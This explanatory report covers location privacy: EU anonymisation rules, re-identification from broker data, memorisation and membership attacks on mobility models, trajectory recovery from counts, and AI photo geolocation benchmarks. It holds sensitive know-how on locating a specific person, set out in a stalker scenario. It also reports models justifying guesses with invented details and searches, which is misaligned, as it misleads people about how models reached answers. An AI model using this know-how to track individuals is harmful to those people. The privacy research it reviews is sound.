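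In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. An advertiser who can use an advertising ID to send one phone a particular advert has already identified its owner in this sense, even if nobody ever learns the owner's name. For most of what brokers sell, cheap agents should therefore make little legal difference.

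Agents that can name people from their traces matter more when a company or university releases the traces without any device ID, on the grounds that naming people would take too much work. That argument is now much weaker for any dataset precise enough to show which building someone lives in. The EDPB weighs the cost of finding a name against its value, and at around $5 a name the value need not be high. It also considers techniques that a recipient could hire someone else to use, so it would be odd to exclude a service that anyone can rent by the minute. A mixed dataset counts as personal data unless its holder treats the anonymous records separately, so a publisher could not defend the whole release on the grounds that agents would fail to name more than half of the people in it.

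If better techniques make identification likely, anonymous data become personal again, and whoever is processing them becomes answerable for that processing. The EDPB therefore recommends reassessing anonymity periodically. A ban on re-identification in the contract of sale is not enough, since the parties can change or ignore it.

Uniqueness is also only one part of the legal test. The EDPB separately considers whether a record is unique, whether someone can link it to another record about the same person, and whether it supports a specific inference about that person. If the answer to all three is no, the data are anonymous; otherwise they need further analysis. *Anonymisation After SRB* (2026), a commentary on the draft, identifies the harder question as whether uniqueness lets the holder single out the person and treat them differently.

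Whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. A hospital may be able to identify patients in records that are anonymous to an outside institute. A European Commission proposal would have gone further. Under it, data that a company could not itself link to a person would not become personal for that company just because a later recipient could make the link, as reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This could have left a large gap for location data, since a firm with no interest in names could have sold traces to one with a team of agents to identify people. The EDPB's draft takes the opposite view where such a transfer is reasonably likely. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position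 keeps the existing definition of personal data. The final text still depends on negotiations with the European Parliament.

### What would name the nurse

A stranger who bought the broker's dataset and ran agents on the nurse's trace would have a fair chance of failing to identify her. She rents a flat, so her address leads to a building full of people. She also works rotating shifts, so her phone is at the hospital on some nights. This could mislead any method that infers home from night-time location, although several months of data would probably correct the error. The hospital employs hundreds of people and may not publish the names of its nurses. If no register listed her at the flat and she had no public professional profile, the search would probably end with a list of the building's residents.

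A public profile that gives her name and her job at the hospital would pick her out from the building's other residents if another source listed her as living there. Neither page would look like a disclosure of her movements.

Someone who already knows her has a much easier task. Being hard to look up protects her from strangers, but a former partner would not need a directory. He could search the dataset for a phone that is regularly at both her building and the hospital where she works. If the data are precise to the building, hers may well be the only match, and if a colleague lives in the same building, their different shifts would distinguish them. He would then know that the weekly visits to the clinic were hers.

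Only drastic changes to the data would protect her from both. Krumm's most accurate method still found some home addresses until he deleted every point within two kilometres of the home. Rounding positions to a five-kilometre grid also stopped it. Deleting the points around the nurse's flat would still leave the hospital, the clinic and a gap in the part of town where she lives, which her former partner would recognise. Golle and Partridge concluded that when a trace reveals both home and work, the positions have to be no more precise than a county.

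## What models trained on movement data remember and predict

A company that trains a mobility model on people's location traces can expose their movements by selling the model's predictions, even if it keeps the traces on its own servers or deletes them. How much the predictions reveal depends on what the model has retained from its training data.

A next-place predictor estimates how likely each place on the map is to be a person's next stop. If it gives a high probability to the clinic on the mornings when the nurse goes there, and few other hospital workers go there, it has probably retained her own visits. Predicting that she will go home after a night shift does not show that the model has kept her data, because other workers do the same.

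The clinic prediction is a sign of memorisation, in which a model favours the exact data it learned from over equally plausible alternatives. Kouam and colleagues point out that memorisation is hard to establish in movement data. Storing a stranger's phone number doesn't help a language model write, so it is plainly a fault, but storing someone's workplace or clinic improves a mobility model's predictions, even though people would want to keep such regular destinations private.

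### Why the standard measure misleads

The usual measure of memorisation in language models is exposure, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019. Researchers plant a made-up secret, such as a random ID number, in the training text. After training, they rank it against all the other numbers of the same format by the likelihood the model assigns to each:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

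Here |R| is the number of candidates, and rank 1 is the most likely. A secret that ranks first among 1,000 candidates has an exposure of about 10 bits. One that ranks 500th has an exposure of 1 bit, which is roughly what chance would produce. With only 50 candidates, a top-ranked secret has an exposure of about 5.6 bits.

This dependence on the number of candidates is a problem for movement data, because some people's traces have many plausible alternatives and others have few. Two people's traces could score 10 and 5.6 even though the model ranks each one first among its candidates.

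Fair alternatives for comparison are also harder to find. Any nine-digit number is as plausible as any other, but a trace made of random places might cross the city every half hour. A model would rank almost any real trace above it, even one it was not trained on.

Finally, one planted secret gives a single score for the whole model, which may not reflect the exposure of each person whose trace is in the training data. Kouam and colleagues planted an artificial trace in each of their models to see whether its exposure matched that of the real traces. In some models it scored far higher than the real traces, and in another it scored near the bottom of their range.

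### How much the prediction models remembered

Kouam and colleagues therefore compared each training trace with real traces from people who move in a similar way. In their main test, they reduced every trace to how far, and in which direction, the person moved in each half hour. Two people who stay in all morning and then travel five kilometres east look the same in this form, wherever they live. The researchers sorted the traces into 2,000 groups with similar movements and trained each model on one trace from each group. The other traces in the group became the reference set, with more added where possible to bring it to at least 100. A model that had learned only how people move should rate the training trace and its reference traces about equally.

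They used three metrics. The first is exposure, calculated within the reference set. The second, exposure preference, is the trace's rank divided by the size of the set, so a value near 0 means that the model ranks the training trace near the top. Preference equals 2 to the power of minus the exposure, so it holds the same information, but it makes people easier to compare. A trace ranked first scores 0.001 among 1,000 alternatives and 0.02 among 50, both clearly close to 0. The third metric, exposure magnitude, is the gap between the model's score for the trace and its average score for the references.

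The data came from phone networks in Shanghai and Shenzhen and from the Japanese dataset YJMob100K, all cut into three-day traces. The table shows the results for a simple recurrent neural network, which reads a trace one step at a time.

| Dataset | Users | Next place predicted correctly | Median exposure | Training traces in the most favoured 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 6,132 | 73.2% | 1.79 | 21.8% |
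| Shenzhen | 78,591 | 89.7% | 4.19 | 67% |
| YJMob100K | 99,610 | 18.2% | 5.64 | 88.9% |

If a model treated training traces like any others, about 10% of them would fall in the last column. Kouam and colleagues report strong memorisation signals in up to 85% of training traces in some settings. The models' error on held-out data was still falling when training ended, so they were not overfitted in the usual sense. Memorisation was strongest in the dataset where the model was usually wrong, so it did not require good predictions.

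These figures probably overstate how much the models memorized about individuals. The reference traces have the same shape as the training trace but run through other parts of the city. With only 2,000 training traces and more than 30,000 map squares in YJMob100K, many references must pass through squares that rarely or never appeared in training, and the model would score those traces low for that reason alone. The researchers also trained on the most central trace in each group, which may be easier to predict. They acknowledge that models may learn popular places because many people visit them, and leave it to future work to separate this effect from memorization of one person's movements.

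In Shenzhen, Kouam and colleagues classed 9.5% of users as "routiners", who return to the same few places, and 25.2% as "scouters", who keep exploring new ones. The model memorised routiners much more strongly than scouters, probably because a place someone visits every day appears many times in the training data. Memorisation was associated with repetitive movement in all three datasets. The researchers suggest that in YJMob100K, where most people's movements are varied, the model also memorises because it has few shared patterns to learn and stores traces instead.

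Memorisation was strongest for the places in a whole trace, weaker for pairs such as home and work, and usually slight for a single four-hour stretch. Every type of model showed some memorisation, including one that uses only the last two places. The smallest neural network had the highest average exposure in Shenzhen, so making a model smaller is not a reliable defence.

### Getting movements back out of a model

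A memorised trace harms someone only if an outsider can extract it. Kouam and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day trace and asks the model to continue it, keeping the five most likely versions at each step. They measured how highly the model ranked the true continuation, not how often the attack succeeded. More strongly memorised traces tended to be easier to recover, though the difference was small in Shenzhen. In another test, the attacker knew a person's home and tried to find their workplace. Memorisation made this easier in Shanghai but made little difference in the other two datasets.

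Models that accept a user's ID as an input are easier to attack. In *Where Have You Been?*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked such models, which were trained on Foursquare and Gowalla check-ins to recommend the next place to visit. Their simplest attack queries the model for the same user's next place from many random starting points and averages the scores. A place with a high average score is probably the one the user visits most. In a trial with ten users, 32.5% of the queries returned the user's most common place, although it made up only 18.7% of their data. A random guess would be right 0.04% of the time.

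The attacker needs the user's ID and the model's score for every place. An ordinary customer of an app would not normally see these, but an employee or a business partner with direct access to the model might. Cai and colleagues describe a company that deletes its location records when the permitted storage period ends but keeps the model. The attacks would still work, so deleting the records would not remove the data in any way that matters to the user.

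### Testing whether someone's data were used

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular person's data contributed to a model or a published statistic. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a dataset covers the movements of people with Alzheimer's disease, showing that someone is in it reveals the diagnosis.

Cai and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a record was in the recommendation models' training data. They trained many "shadow" models, some with the target's record and some without, and checked which set the real model's behaviour resembled more closely. This isolates the effect of one record, which a comparison with other people's traces cannot do. The attack worked far better than chance, although whole traces were harder to detect than single places. Places with few visitors were the easiest to detect, as were the traces of people with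 few check-ins.

This is consistent with the finding that people with regular routines are at greater risk, because the attacks exploit different things. The movements of someone who visits few places are easy to extract because there are few likely continuations. In Cai and colleagues' tests, too, extraction worked best on such people. Someone whose data look like nobody else's is easy to detect in the training data because removing their records changes the model noticeably.

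Membership inference also works on simple counts that contain no names or traces. Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, counted how many of the 10,000 most-used Oyster cards passed through each London public transport station in each hour of a month. Their adversary had the traces of 1,100 cardholders, including the target. The adversary used these traces to build practice counts, half of which included the target, and trained a classifier on them to detect whether the target was included.

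The attack's AUC is the probability that it rates a case that includes the target above one that does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The best classifier averaged 0.83 when the counts covered 100 people. The attack was much weaker when the counts covered 1,000 people, but its AUC was still above 0.6 for 60% of the targets.

Another adversary had no traces but had seen earlier counts for the same groups of people and knew which groups included the target. It reached an AUC of 0.99 even with 9,500 people in each group. Commuters' movements are so similar from week to week that last month's counts are a good guide to this month's. The same attack on San Francisco taxis, whose movements are less regular, did only slightly better than chance for groups of 500.

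Guan, Cretu and colleagues (2024), in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, removed the need for an attacker to hold a thousand people's traces, which few outsiders are likely to have. Their attacker generates artificial traces from the published counts, using an adapted version of the simulation that Farzanehfar and colleagues built to study uniqueness, and trains the attack on them. For counts covering 1,000 people, the attack reached an AUC of 0.99 on both phone records and tweets from Milan. Hourly counts for a whole city contain many zeros and ones, and a single zero at a place and time the target visited shows that the target is not in the data.

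The assumption that the attacker knows everywhere the target went is strong. But the attacker still reached an AUC of 0.84 on the phone records with only a random tenth of the target's location points, even though the publisher had added enough noise to hide any single visit.

### Rebuilding traces from counts

An attacker may also be able to recover whole traces from counts without prior knowledge of anyone in them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, started with the number of phones at each mast in every half hour. Their method tries to match each unidentified phone in one half hour to a phone in the next.

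Between midnight and 6 a.m., the method assumes that people stay put, so it links each dot to the nearest one in the next half hour. During the day, it assumes that people keep moving at the same speed in the same direction. Each dot can have only one successor, so it chooses the set of links with the smallest total error across everybody. It then joins one day's traces to the next by pairing those that visit the same masts in similar proportions.

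Xu and colleagues recovered individual traces from location counts, placing 73% of points correctly for 100,000 customers of a Chinese phone network over one week, and 91% for about 15,500 users of an app over two weeks. The traces have no names, but the two most-visited places were enough to single out more than 95% of them. Reporting the network's counts by district instead of by mast sector raised accuracy to 89%, because people's coarse movements are easier to predict, but it cut the share of traces that two places singled out to 62%. When the researchers varied the sample size, accuracy was about 99% for 1,000 people and fell as the samples grew. They give a figure of around 50% for 100,000 people in this test, which is hard to reconcile with the 73% they report for the network's 100,000 customers.

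D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the attack because the original data and code were not public. On GPS data from Beijing, their version got at most 41% of points right. They raised the best result to 54% by letting the attack learn common routes as it ran and compare each day with several earlier days instead of only the last. The best result for taxis in Porto was 32%. They concluded that the leak was real but that the original figures were exaggerated, because the private datasets suited the method unusually well.

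Their own Beijing datasets covered only 37 to 43 people, and the researchers had shifted the traces onto the same dates and padded them by repeating the last known place. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that fewer people should make the attack easier, but the shifting and padding could easily have hidden the daily routines the attack relies on.

Neither study shows how well the attack would work on counts that a phone company publishes. Both versions need counts that cover exactly the same people in every time slot. Xu and colleagues met this condition by filling the gaps in each trace before counting. On a real network, people switch off their phones and visitors arrive, so the attack would probably work less well than in either test.

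### Whether synthetic traces are private

Developers often present synthetic traces as private because a generator starts from random noise and its output does not record a real person's movements. In *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026) examined whether and how the developers of representative generators had tested this claim. Most had not tested it, and none had used membership inference.

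Bouras and colleagues then ran membership tests on four generators, with full access to each model. Two were generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces traces while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. If the second network has memorised its training traces, it should rate them as more likely to be real than unfamiliar ones. The other two were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted traces and should make smaller errors on traces they have memorised.

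The attack on MoveSim, one of the adversarial networks, had an AUC of 0.70. On the other three models, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.50, no better than guessing. The difference may come from the training data as much as from the models' design. MoveSim was trained on GeoLife, which covers only 182 people, while both diffusion models were trained on taxi trips in Chengdu. An AUC near 0.5 is also an average, so a few people could still be badly exposed. The attack on MoveSim would be harder for someone who had only the synthetic traces than it was for the researchers, who had the whole model.

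The privacy tests that developers run can be misleading. Some generators alter real traces, so every output corresponds to one real person. Cherigui and colleagues call these blurring models. One argument for their safety was that trajectory-user linking failed on the altered traces. Cherigui and colleagues argue that passing this test gives a false sense of privacy, and they devised a membership attack specifically against these models.

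Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldMove, a global open data for human mobility*, trained a diffusion model on real GPS, phone and card-payment records and used it to generate synthetic movement traces for more than 1,600 cities. They report that a privacy attack succeeded only 50–60% of the time. But that attack tried to tell real traces from synthetic ones, so the result shows that the synthetic traces are realistic. It does not show whether an attacker could tell whose traces were in the training data.

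### What carries over to large models

None of these studies attacked a general-purpose foundation model of movement or a language model used to predict movement. A search found no extraction or membership tests on trajectory foundation models. Cai and colleagues suggest that their methods would help measure leakage from both kinds of model, but they did not test this. Kouam and colleagues excluded language models because those used to predict movement have usually not been trained on the movement datasets in question.

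The risk is clearest for models that keep a separate representation of each person, as TraXion does with its "signatures". Cai and colleagues' extraction attack repeatedly queries a model about one user. A foundation model could be attacked the same way if its operator let customers query it by user, however large its training set was.

The effect of training on more data is harder to predict. Kouam and colleagues trained each of their models on 2,000 traces, while UniTraj was trained on 2.45 million. With more people passing through each busy place, one person's visits should have less influence on what the model predicts there. But a small clinic may still have only one regular visitor in a dataset covering many cities, and rarely visited places were the easiest to detect in Cai and colleagues' tests. A model trained on more data could therefore retain less about the average person and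 still expose the people with the most unusual destinations.

How a model represents places may matter more for privacy than its size. WorldMove's generator describes each square kilometre by its population, its mix of shops and services, its popularity and its position within the city. To produce traces for a new city, it picks the squares that best match the kinds of place it has generated. If the model was not trained on traces from that city, the output cannot reveal where any resident goes. In the cities that supplied the training data, the same description could identify the original square. The developers have released the trained model, so outsiders could test this, but attackers would have the same access.

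Whether a language model could leak movement traces depends mainly on whether it was trained on them. Researchers first measured memorisation in language models, so there is no reason to expect that one fine-tuned on movement records would be free of the risk. A general model that receives a list of someone's recent places in a prompt cannot have memorised that person's movements unless they happened to be in its training text, but it can still correctly predict where the person will go next. Given two weeks of the nurse's movements, it might work out when her flat is likely to be empty, and removing every memorised trace from every mobility model would not prevent that.

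## Working out where a photograph was taken

The nurse's photographs can expose her without any movement data. They show the skyline from her balcony and the name over the café door, and a capable model can use either to estimate where she was standing. Photo geolocation is the use of a photograph's visible content, without location metadata, to estimate where it was taken.

Other techniques can also reveal a photograph's location or subject, but they rely on different evidence. Reading metadata works only if the phone's coordinates are still in the file. Reverse image search looks for identical or very similar pictures on the web, so it usually fails on a scene that nobody has published. Face recognition tries to name the person in the picture. Willison describes a test in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that shows how little photo geolocation depends on metadata. A strong player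 of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of Google Street View scenes, gave OpenAI's o3 model a photograph whose metadata falsely placed it in suburban Bangkok. The model rejected those coordinates because the picture showed a coffee-growing part of the Andes.

People were locating photographs by eye long before computers could. In 1906 the explorer Frederick Cook claimed to have climbed Denali, the highest mountain in North America, and offered as proof a photograph he said showed the summit. According to *Geolocation*, a lecture on the history of the field, the climber Bradford Washburn found the real spot in 1956, a small outcrop 19 miles from the peak.

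### From matching photographs to reading them

IM2GPS (2008) was the earliest system to try to locate photographs taken anywhere on the planet. It compared each new photograph with about 6 million geotagged Flickr photographs, using features such as colour and texture, and estimated the location from the closest matches. This works well when the collection includes the same place, but Haas, Skreta and colleagues point out in *PIGEON* (2023) that covering the whole planet would take an enormous number of pictures.

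Google's PlaNet (2016) divides the Earth's surface into cells and uses a neural network to predict which one a photograph was taken in. It uses cells because networks had done badly at predicting latitude and longitude directly. One likely reason is that a beach photograph, for example, might come from Florida or Thailand. A model that can give only one pair of coordinates may settle on a point between the two, which is wrong, whereas a model that chooses among cells can give both places a high probability.

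PIGEON, the Stanford system that Haas and colleagues built, improved on this. Its cells follow national and regional borders, since road markings and signs often change there. During training, cells near the correct one earn partial credit:

credit = e^(−(dᵢ − d₀)/75)

Here dᵢ is the distance in kilometres from the photograph's true location to the centre of cell i, and d₀ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. A cell whose centre is 75 km further away gets 0.37, one 150 km further away gets 0.14, and one on another continent gets almost 0. After picking the most likely cells, PIGEON chooses a point by comparing the photograph with clusters of training photographs inside them. It placed 40.4% of its guesses within 25 km of the true location and beat a leading professional GeoGuessr player in all six matches. But it used four Street View images of each location, facing different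 directions, whereas a holiday photo shows only one view.

GeoCLIP does away with cells. It builds on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions to produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its caption. GeoCLIP replaces the captions with coordinates (Zhang and Cheng, 2025, *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*). To locate a new photograph, it looks for the coordinates whose list of numbers is closest to the photograph's.

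General vision-language models seem to pick up geography from their training on text. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how well a simple predictor could recover a photograph's location from a model's internal representation of it. Models trained on images alone did poorly, and a much smaller model trained with captions beat one of the largest image-only models. For photographs of signs and text, only the models trained with language had usable location information in their representations.

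A vision-language model can combine clues much as a person would. In one of Zhang and Cheng's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the name "GAMBIR" and a railway company's logo, recognised the national monument in the distance, and correctly placed the photograph near Gambir station in Jakarta. Other useful clues include the shape of utility poles and bollards, road markings, plants and house styles.

Zhang and Cheng sorted the clues that Gemini mentioned in its reasoning on 300 street scenes. Building style came up in 97% of the scenes. Gemini's errors were smallest when it cited stations or bus stops, and next smallest when it cited written text. That ranking makes sense, since a station name is far more specific to one place than a style of balcony. But the ranking relies on the model's own explanations, and *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) found such explanations unreliable. It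 compared models' explanations with those of three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion. The models tended to name a place first and then justify it, sometimes citing details that were not in the picture or searches they had not made.

Until recently, specialised systems looked better than general models, partly because of a flaw in the tests. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in four of the five standard test sets, 56% to 98% of the pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the specialised systems' reference data, so a system could do well by recognising a photographer's camera and habits. GeoRanker, one of the best specialised systems, placed 25% of one set of Flickr photographs within 1 km of the correct location after Jiang and colleagues removed random pictures from its reference data. When they instead removed the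 same number of the test photographers' other pictures, it placed only 12%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model that uses no reference collection, placed 24%.

### Scoring a guess

Researchers usually report some combination of the median error, the share of guesses within 1 km and the game score. The median error is the distance that half of the guesses beat. The game score imitates GeoGuessr's own points system, which the company does not publish but which players and researchers have worked out. For a guess d kilometres from the right place,

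score = 5000 × e^(−d/1492.7)

A guess 5 km away scores 4,983 out of 5,000, and a guess 500 metres away scores 4,998. The difference is only 0.3% of the maximum, although 5 km can be the far side of a city and 500 metres may be a short walk. The score separates countries and continents much better, since a guess 200 km away scores 4,373 and one 2,000 km away scores 1,309.

*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), written for the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, scores location guesses on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, so improving a guess from 5 km to 500 metres raises the score as much as improving it from 500 km to 50 km.

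A median can also be misleading, because guesses tend to be either very good or very bad. In Zhang and Cheng's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median error of 1.1 km but a mean error of 141 km. They suggest that models do well when they find one decisive clue and otherwise rely on vague ones. For example, a building in the Spanish colonial style might suggest Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, which are thousands of kilometres apart. For privacy, the share of guesses within 1 km is the most useful of the three measures, because those guesses come close to revealing where someone was.

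### Results from autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports the largest recent test. Anthropic gave models 6,000 Flickr photographs spread across the continents, after removing pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no metadata, search or other tools. Anthropic compared the results with figures that Haas and colleagues had published for GeoGuessr players, based on 458 duels on Street View scenes.

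| Model or group of players | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| *GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01%)* | *151 km* | – |
| *GeoGuessr Master Division* | *174 km* | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| *GeoGuessr Gold Division* | *1,714 km* | – |

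Even the best model missed by more than 37 km on half of the photographs. On almost a quarter, it came within 1 km of the true location, though a circle of that radius covers about three square kilometres and can hold tens of thousands of people in a dense city.

Flickr photographs may have been in the models' training data, but Anthropic repeated the test on pictures newer than that data and got similar results. Bellingcat used 52 photographs that had never been online, many of them deliberately hard. Claude Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on these. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 (19%) within 1 km, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. Jiang and colleagues found similar 1 km rates for general models on Flickr photographs, with 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The best general models can therefore probably place about a fifth to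 a quarter of varied photographs within 1 km.

A newer test gave a more striking figure from far less evidence. 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by the fact-checking team of the Chinese news site known in English as The Paper, used ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country. ChatGPT, running GPT-6, could search the web and had a median error of 0.39 km. For a seaside photograph from Chile, it found a government decree that listed a pier and promenade like those in the picture. But with ten photographs, the median lies halfway between the fifth- and sixth-best guesses, so one picture can change it greatly. DeepSeek's median, for example, was 420 km, although half of its guesses were within 25 km. The fact-checkers ran the test once and warn against reading much into it.

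Kimi K3's result matters more than its median error suggests, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision. Its median error was the same as Sonnet 5's, but it placed about 1.7 times as many photographs within 1 km, close to Opus 5's share. Open-weight models were much further behind closed ones a year earlier. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models. On about 3,000 Flickr photographs, the best open-weight model placed 8.7% within 1 km, compared with 19.1% for GPT-4.1. The two tests used different photographs, so the gaps are only roughly comparable, but Kimi K3 seems to be about as good as the best closed model was in 2025.

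Small open-weight models, which can run on modest hardware, were still far less accurate in the tests that included them. Qwen2.5-VL-32B placed 3% of Jiang and colleagues' Flickr photographs within 1 km of where they were taken. The four small open-weight models that Talreja and colleagues tested named the right country for 58–69% of street scenes, compared with about 90% for the best closed models.

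### Whether the models are better than people

Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". The figures support this only loosely, because the people and the models did different tasks. The players could look around and move along the street, while the models saw one still picture. Expert players also learn to recognise Street View itself, including the camera car and the image quality, which would not help them with someone's holiday photograph. But Flickr users photograph many well-known places, which are easier to identify than a random stretch of road. A champion's median error on Anthropic's 6,000 photographs is unknown, and could be well above or below 151 km.

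People have done slightly better than models when tested on the same scenes. Talreja and colleagues' three experts named the right country for 90%, 97% and 97% of scenes, and the best model for 91%. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cups, letting them turn, zoom and move through the same streets as the finalists. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km.

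This comparison isn't quite fair either. Counting only the better finalist makes the humans look better, and they also had a map to place their guesses on. The models had up to 40 steps to explore, while the players had one minute. Many of the models' lowest scores came from giving no answer. Claude Fable 5 scored only 2,821 points because it ran out of steps in 15 of the 42 rounds. Opus 4.8 did better, at 4,646 points, when Mao and colleagues let it look around but not move. They did not test the Mythos models, which did best on Anthropic's photographs.

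Postma and Ramalho object to "superhuman" for a different reason. In Bellingcat's work, geolocation means finding the exact spot, because publishing the wrong street can ruin an investigation and a military strike on the wrong building can kill people. They found that some models were very good at finding the general area, but none was close to perfect at finding the exact spot. Mao and colleagues found a similar gap. Their five strongest models named the right country at least 81% of the time but the right street at most 45% of the time, even though they could move around to look for a sign. Only 11 questions asked for the street.

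GeoGuessr players guess quickly from memory, and the best models now probably match or beat them on ordinary photographs. An investigator, however, can spend hours comparing a picture with satellite images until details such as walls and trees line up, much as Washburn did on foot. No test described here shows a model doing that reliably. A model with better tools might, but web search alone didn't consistently help the models that Mao and colleagues tested.

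For privacy, the most useful comparison is between models and ordinary people, because a stalker is unlikely to be a champion or an investigator. *Doxing via the Lens* (Lu, 2026) compared 13 models with 268 people recruited online who had no special skill. Lu gave the models 500 everyday photographs and selfies from six regions of California and asked, "Where is it?" Lu concluded that the models make it easier for people without expertise to find someone, which is a stronger reason for concern than a win over a world champion. The study covers only one US state, and models may know California better than most places.

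Lu also took a stricter test of accuracy from California's privacy law, which treats data from a device as "precise geolocation" if it places someone within 1,850 feet, or about 564 metres. A circle with that radius has less than a third of the area of the 1 km circle that most studies use.

### Why some photographs give so much away

The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on the test photographs. In Grainge and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 placed 61% of a set of pictures resembling social media posts within 1 km of where they were taken. About 85% of those pictures contained text. It placed 23% and 19% of two sets of Flickr photographs within that distance. On street views from around the world, many of them rural, it placed only 11.6% within 100 km.

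Street views are not inherently hard to locate. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% of Zhang and Cheng's street views within 1 km, but each was a full panorama taken within about 10 km of the centre of one of the world's most populous cities. Clues such as shop signs, transport stops and unusual buildings are common there but rare on country roads. Pictures of city life are also more like what people post, so the 61% may be a better guide than the 24% from Flickr for a photograph of a café, though it is a poor guide for a photograph of a field.

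Models also tend to guess famous places. In an example from Anthropic, Mythos 5 correctly located a photograph of the Stag's Head, a pub in Cape Town, but the name led Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to think of a better-known pub in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 finally guessed Wellington, and Opus 5 guessed Melbourne. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) found a similar bias in Korean street views, where models' guesses were skewed towards the main cities. This bias may make people in small towns safer, but a wrong guess can also send an adversary to someone else's neighbourhood.

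Wang, Shao and Kim gave models pictures alone, pictures with a caption describing what the place was for, and pictures with a caption containing the sort of revealing detail that people post. The models guessed locations much more accurately with the revealing captions, and the type of input affected accuracy more than the model's size or design did. A remark such as "five minutes from work" under the nurse's balcony photograph could therefore undo the protection that an ordinary-looking view gives her.

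She would also struggle to judge which of her pictures are safe. The Chinese fact-checkers rated the difficulty of their ten photographs before the test. All six tools placed a picture from Spain within 1 km, although the fact-checkers had rated it as medium difficulty. They thought a Los Angeles street with a landmark and a legible bus-stop sign would be easiest, but it came seventh in the tools' combined scores, mainly because Gemini put it in Japan.

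These tests also ask models to search the whole world, but someone looking for the nurse would rarely start with no idea where she lives. A former partner knows her city, and a stranger could learn it from her profile. Telling the model the city would rule out the errors of hundreds of kilometres that dominate the averages. That would leave the last few kilometres, where models are least reliable but a person with a map and a list of candidate streets could finish the search in an afternoon.

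## Combining clues into a record of someone's movements

A single photograph shows only where the nurse was once, however accurately a model locates it. Combining everything she has posted over the years can reveal her pattern of life, and so where she will probably be next Thursday.

Weak clues can together reveal a person's location because each one rules out some of the places that fit the others. Suppose the view from someone's balcony fits five neighbourhoods along a river, and their remark about a ten-minute bicycle ride to the hospital fits four. Perhaps only one neighbourhood fits both.

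### Ten photographs instead of one

In Anthropic's test on Flickr photographs, the best model placed 23.7% within 1 km. If each of ten photographs had that chance independently of the others, the chance that the model placed at least one of them would be

1 − (1 − 0.237)¹⁰ ≈ 0.93

The nurse's photographs are not independent, because most of them come from the same city. If the model is bad at locating photographs from that city, it will probably do badly on all ten. Suppose that 30% of people live in recognisable places, where a model locates 65% of their photographs, and that everyone else lives where it locates only 6%. The average is still 23.7%, but ten photographs now give a 62% chance of at least one success. That chance is nearly 100% for people in the recognisable places and 46% for everyone else.

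An observer also doesn't know which of the ten guesses are correct. But correct guesses for photographs taken around the nurse's home should fall close together, while wrong ones could land anywhere. If the photographs were independent, the chance of at least two correct guesses would be about 73%. When two guesses fall within a couple of kilometres of each other and the rest are spread over three countries, the pair is probably right.

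Agreement between location guesses is weaker evidence when the observer already knows the city, because wrong guesses within it can land close together by chance. If eight wrong guesses fell at random across a city of 300 square kilometres, about one pair would be within 2 km of each other. Models' bias towards famous places can also make their mistakes cluster, so three guesses around an ordinary residential street are better evidence than three around the main square.

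### Locating people from what they write

A model can locate a person from text alone. Anthropic gave six models a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users and asked where each user lived. The posts came from GeoText, a public collection of geotagged tweets from 2010 that replaces usernames with codes. Anthropic took a user's home to be the center of the small cluster of points where they had tweeted most. The models could search the web, but a monitor blocked any search that contained a user's code or a run of words copied from a post.

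The three best models, all versions of Claude, had median errors of 20 to 22 km, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had a median error of 26 km. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 km. The models had not simply memorised the collection, since they did no better than the New York guess when Anthropic gave them only the codes of 185 users.

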